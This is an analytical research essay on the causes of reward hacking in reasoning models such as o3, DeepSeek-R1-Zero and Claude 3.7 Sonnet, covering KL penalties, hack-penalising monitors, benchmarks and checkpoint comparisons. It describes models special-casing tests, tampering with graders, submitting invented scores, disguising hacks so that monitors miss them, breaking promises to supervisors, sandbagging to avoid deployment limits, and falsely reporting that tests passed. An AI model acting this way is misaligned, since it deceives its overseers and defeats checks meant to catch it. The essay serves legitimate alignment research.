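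Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate work by Apollo Research and OpenAI using OLMo 3, which has public versions from before and after its training on checkable rewards, and found no such increase. The reason might be that OLMo was trained on tasks with few loopholes, but it might also be the model's size or the length of the run. None of these experiments compares narrow training with varied training at equal compute, so the claim about variety still rests mainly on theory.

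A general habit of seeking reward would fit o3's response to the threat of disqualification. But a weak KL penalty could have helped that habit develop, and the two causes are hard to separate even in principle. More training usually moves a model further from its reference model, so a long run with a small penalty could end further from it than a short run with no penalty.

### Training that removes or hides hacks

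Developers who notice hacking during training can run a monitor on the model's answers and subtract points when it detects a hack. In *Steering RL Training*, this penalty reduced hacking to about 0% without harming honest performance when the monitor was always right. Discarding the flagged answers instead left a hack rate of 0.9%. The model continued to replace the test function in answers that also solved the problem, and the monitor didn't flag those answers.

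Even an accurate monitor can leave hacking profitable. In these experiments, a well-formatted answer earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty for a detected hack was also 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

A wrong answer with no hack earns 0.5, which is still less than a hack earns. In one of three runs with such a monitor, the model learned to hack. Wong and colleagues estimate that honest attempts earn about 1.25 on average when the model solves 35% of its problems, after allowing for false alarms. With these rewards, a model does best by trying honestly when it has a fair chance of solving a problem and hacking when it doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of special-casing only after repeated failures could therefore be left over from training that partly corrected its hacking. The habit could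 also have arisen without any correction, since a hack always adds the most reward on problems the model can't solve.

Monitors that a developer could build in practice did worse. The 2026 study separately used a language model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe was trained on other kinds of deceptive behaviour. In most runs, the model learned to hack despite the penalties. The 2025 post reported success with a probe, but that probe was trained on examples of the same kind of hack, which a developer wouldn't have for an unknown loophole.

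Some of these models learned to disguise their hacks. When they were trained against the judge, the share of hacks followed by an explanatory passage rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both additions made hacks harder for the judge to recognize. Over three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other language models not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Training against one monitor could therefore also lower the hack rates that METR and AISI measure with different monitors.

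Better corrections can remove most of the hacking. In the biography task, the original judge made no difference. Wong and colleagues then used a more capable judge, made it flag more answers and replaced some of the hardest subjects with easier ones, and the hack rate fell by 86 percentage points. Wu and Tang reduced the reward for answers when the model's internal state suggested that it was about to take a shortcut. Their best version lowered the hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama.

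A less direct method is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer uses a system prompt that permits or even encourages hacking, then removes it afterwards. The hope is that the model learns to hack when invited to rather than in general. In *Steering RL Training*, this gave modest protection that varied widely from run to run, and the most protective prompt also damaged coding performance the most. According to the same post, Anthropic found in its production experiments that inoculation prompting limited the spread of hacking into other misbehaviour, but didn't investigate how much the trained models still hacked. Where the method works, a model may hack throughout training but seldom do so for ordinary users.

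Training on preferences could raise or lower the hack rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic built pairs of answers to requests of varying harmfulness and, when neither answer broke its rules, preferred the one that was more helpful and refused less. The model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals in its standard mode than its predecessor. A model that has learned to refuse less might also be less willing to stop and admit that it can't pass a test. That could increase hacking, since an option to stop reduced hacking considerably on some benchmarks. Anthropic reports nothing about such a side effect, so this is only a possibility.

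Other training could reduce hacking as a by-product. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. If honesty about code improved in the same way, a company could lower its model's hack rate without repairing its coding tasks or changing the KL penalty used in coding training.

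The public record covers these causes very unevenly. Only a flawed reward is documented for either model.

| Possible cause | OpenAI's o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Plausible: OpenAI found loopholes in its training of one of its reasoning models | Documented: Anthropic attributes special-casing to reward hacking in training |
| Training tasks too hard to solve honestly | Difficulty not published | Difficulty not published, but special-casing mostly follows repeated failures |
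| Hacks in earlier training data | Unknown | Unknown: Anthropic used some data that it generated itself |
| Amount and variety of reinforcement learning | Described as large-scale, without figures | No figures |
| Later corrections | Unknown | Anthropic changed its training to reduce special-casing but hasn't explained how |
| Weak or absent KL penalty | β not published | β not published |

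## Comparisons between related models, and how much they prove

Comparing closely related models can narrow the possible causes of reward hacking. Two models with the same base, two checkpoints from one training run, or two generations from one company share part of their training, and whatever they share can't explain a difference in how often they hack. But they usually differ in several other ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to any one of them.

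### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Kunvar Thaman, an independent researcher, published the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* in May 2026. Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, it consists of tasks that a model can complete honestly. The tasks involve building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets from many files. Each of these four kinds of task has six steps, which a model may be given separately or in chains. The model has 15 minutes and can use a command shell and a Python interpreter. Its instructions don't mention monitoring.

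A grader that the model cannot access recomputes the correct result. Separately, a set of rules checks the record of commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run can be classed as a hack even if its answer is correct. In one run, o3 had to extract certain entries from a 50 MB log. It found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them.

Thaman tested 13 models on 10 instances of each kind of work and on 35 chains. This gives 275 results per model, counting each step and each chain once. The benchmark also has harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more decoys but the same opportunities to cheat.

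| Model | Hack rate, standard tasks | Hack rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
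| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same base model, so architecture and pretraining can't explain why V3 hacked in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance can't explain the difference either. R1-Zero was only slightly more capable, completing 81.2% of the tasks compared with V3's 77.8%.

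R1-Zero's hacks were also more serious. V3 mostly read files it wasn't meant to use, while R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. When asked to train and evaluate a classifier, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and noticed that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted invented scores and an empty model file.

The paper also reports a similar gap in each of the four kinds of work, with V3 between 0.4% and 0.8%. With about 70 results per kind, a single hack would give a rate of 1.4%, so V3's rates can't be simple shares of the runs described. I would give the breakdown little weight, though the overall gap doesn't depend on it.

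Thaman attributes the gap to post-training, which he describes as focused on supervised fine-tuning for V3 and as reinforcement learning from the base model for R1-Zero. He calls this only an association. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 also went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, on prompts that included code and mathematics, and that it learned from the output of R1-series models. The two models' training therefore differs in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

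Both models were trained with a KL penalty, so they also don't give a clean comparison between training with a penalty and training without one. R1-Zero's coefficient was 0.001, with regular resets of the reference model, and V3's training objective contains the same KL term. R1-Zero shows that a model can hack heavily even when it was trained with a penalty. But it is little evidence against the idea that such models had a weak penalty, because 0.001 with resets is about as weak as a working penalty gets.

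Even with equal coefficients, the two penalties would have preserved different behaviors. R1-Zero's first reference model was the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. V3's reinforcement learning began after supervised fine-tuning, so its reference model had presumably learned to do what a user asks.

DeepSeek-R1 would have been a more useful comparison, but it isn't among the 13 models. It shared R1-Zero's KL settings in its first stage of reinforcement learning, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model also had supervised fine-tuning and later training on helpfulness and harmlessness. If R1 hacked as rarely as V3, something other than those KL settings would have to explain most of R1-Zero's hacking.

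#### The same pattern at other companies

Thaman also finds that at each of the other three companies, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher rate. OpenAI's models fit this pattern best, with rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3. But the companies don't publish how much of each model's training was reinforcement learning, so sorting the models this way takes some guesswork.

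The paper treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as closer to pure reasoning training and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more broadly trained. But Sonnet 4.5 is also newer, and by the time Anthropic trained it, the company had spent at least one generation trying to reduce reward hacking. That effort could just as well explain the fall from 3.9% to zero.

The low rates are also uncertain. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed hacks, but with a sample of that size, the rules could still be missing hacks in up to about 7% of unflagged runs, which is far more than V3's measured rate.

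### Changing the tasks and keeping the model

The benchmark's cleanest comparisons are between versions of the tasks, because the models stay the same. All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones, while cheating was no harder. DeepSeek-V3 hacked as often on the harder tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the standard ones.

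The gap between V3 and R1-Zero depends on how hard the tasks are. R1-Zero hacked 23 times as often as V3 on standard tasks, but only about six times as often on the harder ones.

Closing loopholes affected the hack rate more than difficulty did. Thaman removed the stray files, randomized intermediate outputs, verified each step and protected the grading code. Together these changes cut the average hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Each change alone removed 20% to 42% of the hacking. The 13 models average 4.6% on the standard tasks, so the 6.5% must come from a different mix of runs, but the reduction is too large for that to matter.

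None of this involved training, so it can't tell us what a model would have learned from hardened tasks.

### Checkpoints from one o3 run

One comparison within o3's own training holds nearly everything fixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run in o3's training, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking.

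Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user usually do the same thing. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is a style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

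$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy writes code in style $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model complying, so the model can't simply be copying behaviour it has read about.

They repeated this for three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. That took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

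In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 later on.

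Both checkpoints come from the same run, so a constant β can't explain why they differ. The later checkpoint had received more training, and the comparison is good evidence that more reinforcement learning made this model more attentive to its grader. It doesn't show whether a larger β would have slowed the change. To test that, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with a different β. OpenAI hasn't published the settings, so the KL penalty may also have changed during the run, for example through resets of the reference model.

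Four checkpoints are too few to infer β from the shape of the trend. A habit should eventually level off under a penalty toward a fixed reference model, and might keep growing without one, but the run could have ended before any levelling became visible.

Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model can learn a single trick, like skipping difficult tests, without learning to seek reward in general. When Redwood Research trained Kimi K2.5 to hack, the model's gap on one test rose from 2 to 15 points, far less than GPT-OSS 120B's did. So we can't convert the gap into a hack rate.

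In a March 2026 post about the same part of o3's training, OpenAI reports that the observed rate of successful reward hacking across all the training environments "remained very low". If so, the model's focus on its grader grew even though it was rarely rewarded for hacking. A KL penalty that worked by making individual hacks less rewarding would have had few successful hacks to discourage. Undetected hacks could change this conclusion, and the post covers only part of the training.

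#### What happened before release

The publicly released version of o3 differs from the late checkpoint. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares the two in a simple test. The prompt asks for an odd or even number, but it also contains a stray-looking block of data hinting that the opposite will be rewarded. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3, however the instructions were worded. It didn't follow the hint when the data field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the promise of reward rather than to the presence of a hint.

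Safety training between the late checkpoint and the release probably caused the drop, but its effects were uneven. In a test where the model can falsify records to avoid a penalty, OpenAI found that misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model. In another, where a high score would block the model's deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model falsified fewer records because its motives improved or because it no longer writes down some of its reasoning.

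METR's hack rates for o3 reflect at least two kinds of training, each of which may have had its own KL penalty. Safety training could have hidden much of the earlier stage's effects, although it didn't remove o3's hacking.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4

Anthropic's next generation hacked much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 compares them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests:

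| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone coding tasks, judged by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Hack-prone coding tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, ordinary prompt | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, prompt against hacking | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

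These are the corrected figures. Anthropic originally published 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4 on the impossible tasks with a prompt against hacking. The text below Anthropic's table still gives the old reductions in hacking from the prompt, ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. With the corrected rates, the reductions are about 2.7-fold and 7-fold, so the prompt reduced hacking more for Sonnet 4.

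Telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet not to hard-code test cases, and inviting it to say if a test was wrong, had no visible effect. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model received these instructions in its prompt, special-cased the faulty test anyway and reported that all tests had passed.

Some of the improvement is probably an artefact of task selection. Anthropic picked the hack-prone problems because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to game them, so almost any other model would look better. The hidden tests also show a smaller improvement than the classifier. For Sonnet 4, the classifier's rate fell by a factor of 11 and the hidden-test rate only by half. The difference may be due to honest mistakes, which can also fail hidden tests, or to hacks that the classifier no longer recognizes. The drop is still real, since *ImpossibleBench*, which Anthropic didn't design, also shows a much lower hacking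 rate for Sonnet 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic says it made its training environments harder to exploit, matched their instructions to what they rewarded, and made the reward signal more robust. It also monitored training more closely, with better classifiers and human reviewers trained to spot hacks, and ran the new tests throughout training as an early warning.

The list doesn't mention a KL penalty. Anthropic may have changed β without saying so, and the two generations surely differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't tell us how much each change contributed. But if a weak penalty had been the main problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, I would expect the remedy to include a stronger one. Anthropic mostly describes repairs to the tasks and the reward, which I take as modest evidence that these mattered more than the penalty.

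Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reward hacking rate differed more than tenfold between the two training environments, much as o3's did between METR's two sets of tasks.

### What heavy hacking should do to our beliefs

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of β. We can still use Bayes' rule to estimate how much reward hacking by a model like o3 should change our beliefs about its KL penalty. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the reasoning.

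Suppose that before hearing of any hacking, we think it 70% likely that the developer used a weak penalty or none. Call this hypothesis $W$, and let $H$ be the observation that the model hacks heavily. The rule is

$$P(W\mid H)=\frac{P(H\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(H\mid W)\,P(W)+P(H\mid \text{not }W)\,P(\text{not }W)}$$

Assume that heavy hacking has a probability of 0.7 under a weak or absent penalty. The alternative might be a customary penalty, of roughly the size that researchers have used in experiments. Since UK AISI's coding models learned to hack at β = 0.02 almost as readily as at zero, 0.6 seems a fair probability there. Then

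$$P(W\mid H)=\frac{0.7\times0.7}{0.7\times0.7+0.6\times0.3}\approx0.73$$

The observation has moved us from 70% to 73%, which is hardly worth mentioning.

Now suppose the alternative to a weak penalty is one strong enough to block most hacks, above the threshold calculated earlier. Heavy hacking would then be surprising, say with a probability of 0.1, and the same calculation gives a 94% probability that the penalty was weak. The result changes only because "not weak" has a different meaning here, since the evidence and the starting belief are the same in both cases.

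What matters is the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.2 in one case and 7 in the other. The starting belief matters as well:

| Starting belief in a weak or absent penalty | After heavy hacking, if the alternative is a customary penalty | After heavy hacking, if the alternative is a blocking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 75% |
| 50% | 54% | 88% |
| 70% | 73% | 94% |

A realistic alternative would include both a customary penalty and a blocking one. If we divide the remaining 30% into 25% for the customary penalty and 5% for the blocking one, heavy hacking raises the probability of a weak penalty from 70% to 76%. The probability of a customary penalty falls only from 25% to 23%, while that of a blocking penalty falls from 5% to under 1%. So the hacking is mainly evidence that β wasn't very large. Few people would have expected a large β, given how small the published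 values are.

Adding more cases does not solve this problem, even though several models from several companies hack. At a likelihood ratio of 1.2 per case, it would take about 14 independent cases to get from 70% to 95%, and the cases we have are not independent. The companies train on similar kinds of tasks with similar flaws, and a common flaw would produce hacking in all their models whatever their KL penalties.

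The result also depends on which KL coefficients count as weak. R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001 could count as weak because it allows so much drift, or as customary because a major developer published it. If every small coefficient in use counts as weak, the hypothesis is probably true of most reasoning models, but it does little to explain why one of them hacks more than another.

#### Two recipes with the same hack rate

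The hard task from the earlier worked example shows how different penalties can lead to the same result. On that task, the reference model hacks with probability 0.0009 and succeeds honestly with probability 0.0001. Suppose an evaluation contains many types of such tasks, and a model hacks only on the types whose tests had a loophole in training.

One developer uses β = 0.001 but has repaired the tests for two thirds of the task types. At the exact optimum, its model hacks 90% of the time on the remaining third, so the overall hack rate is 30%. Another developer uses β = 0.16, which is 160 times as large, and has repaired no tests. At the optimum for that value, its model hacks 31% of the time on every task type. An evaluator who saw only the two averages would see almost no difference between the models, and the one with the much weaker penalty would look very slightly better.

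A breakdown by task would distinguish the two models. The first hacks almost always on some types of task and almost never on others, while the second hacks at a moderate rate on all of them. o3's results look more like the first model's, since it eventually hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task and rarely hacked on HCAST. But METR's two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, which could make the hacking rates just as uneven at any β.
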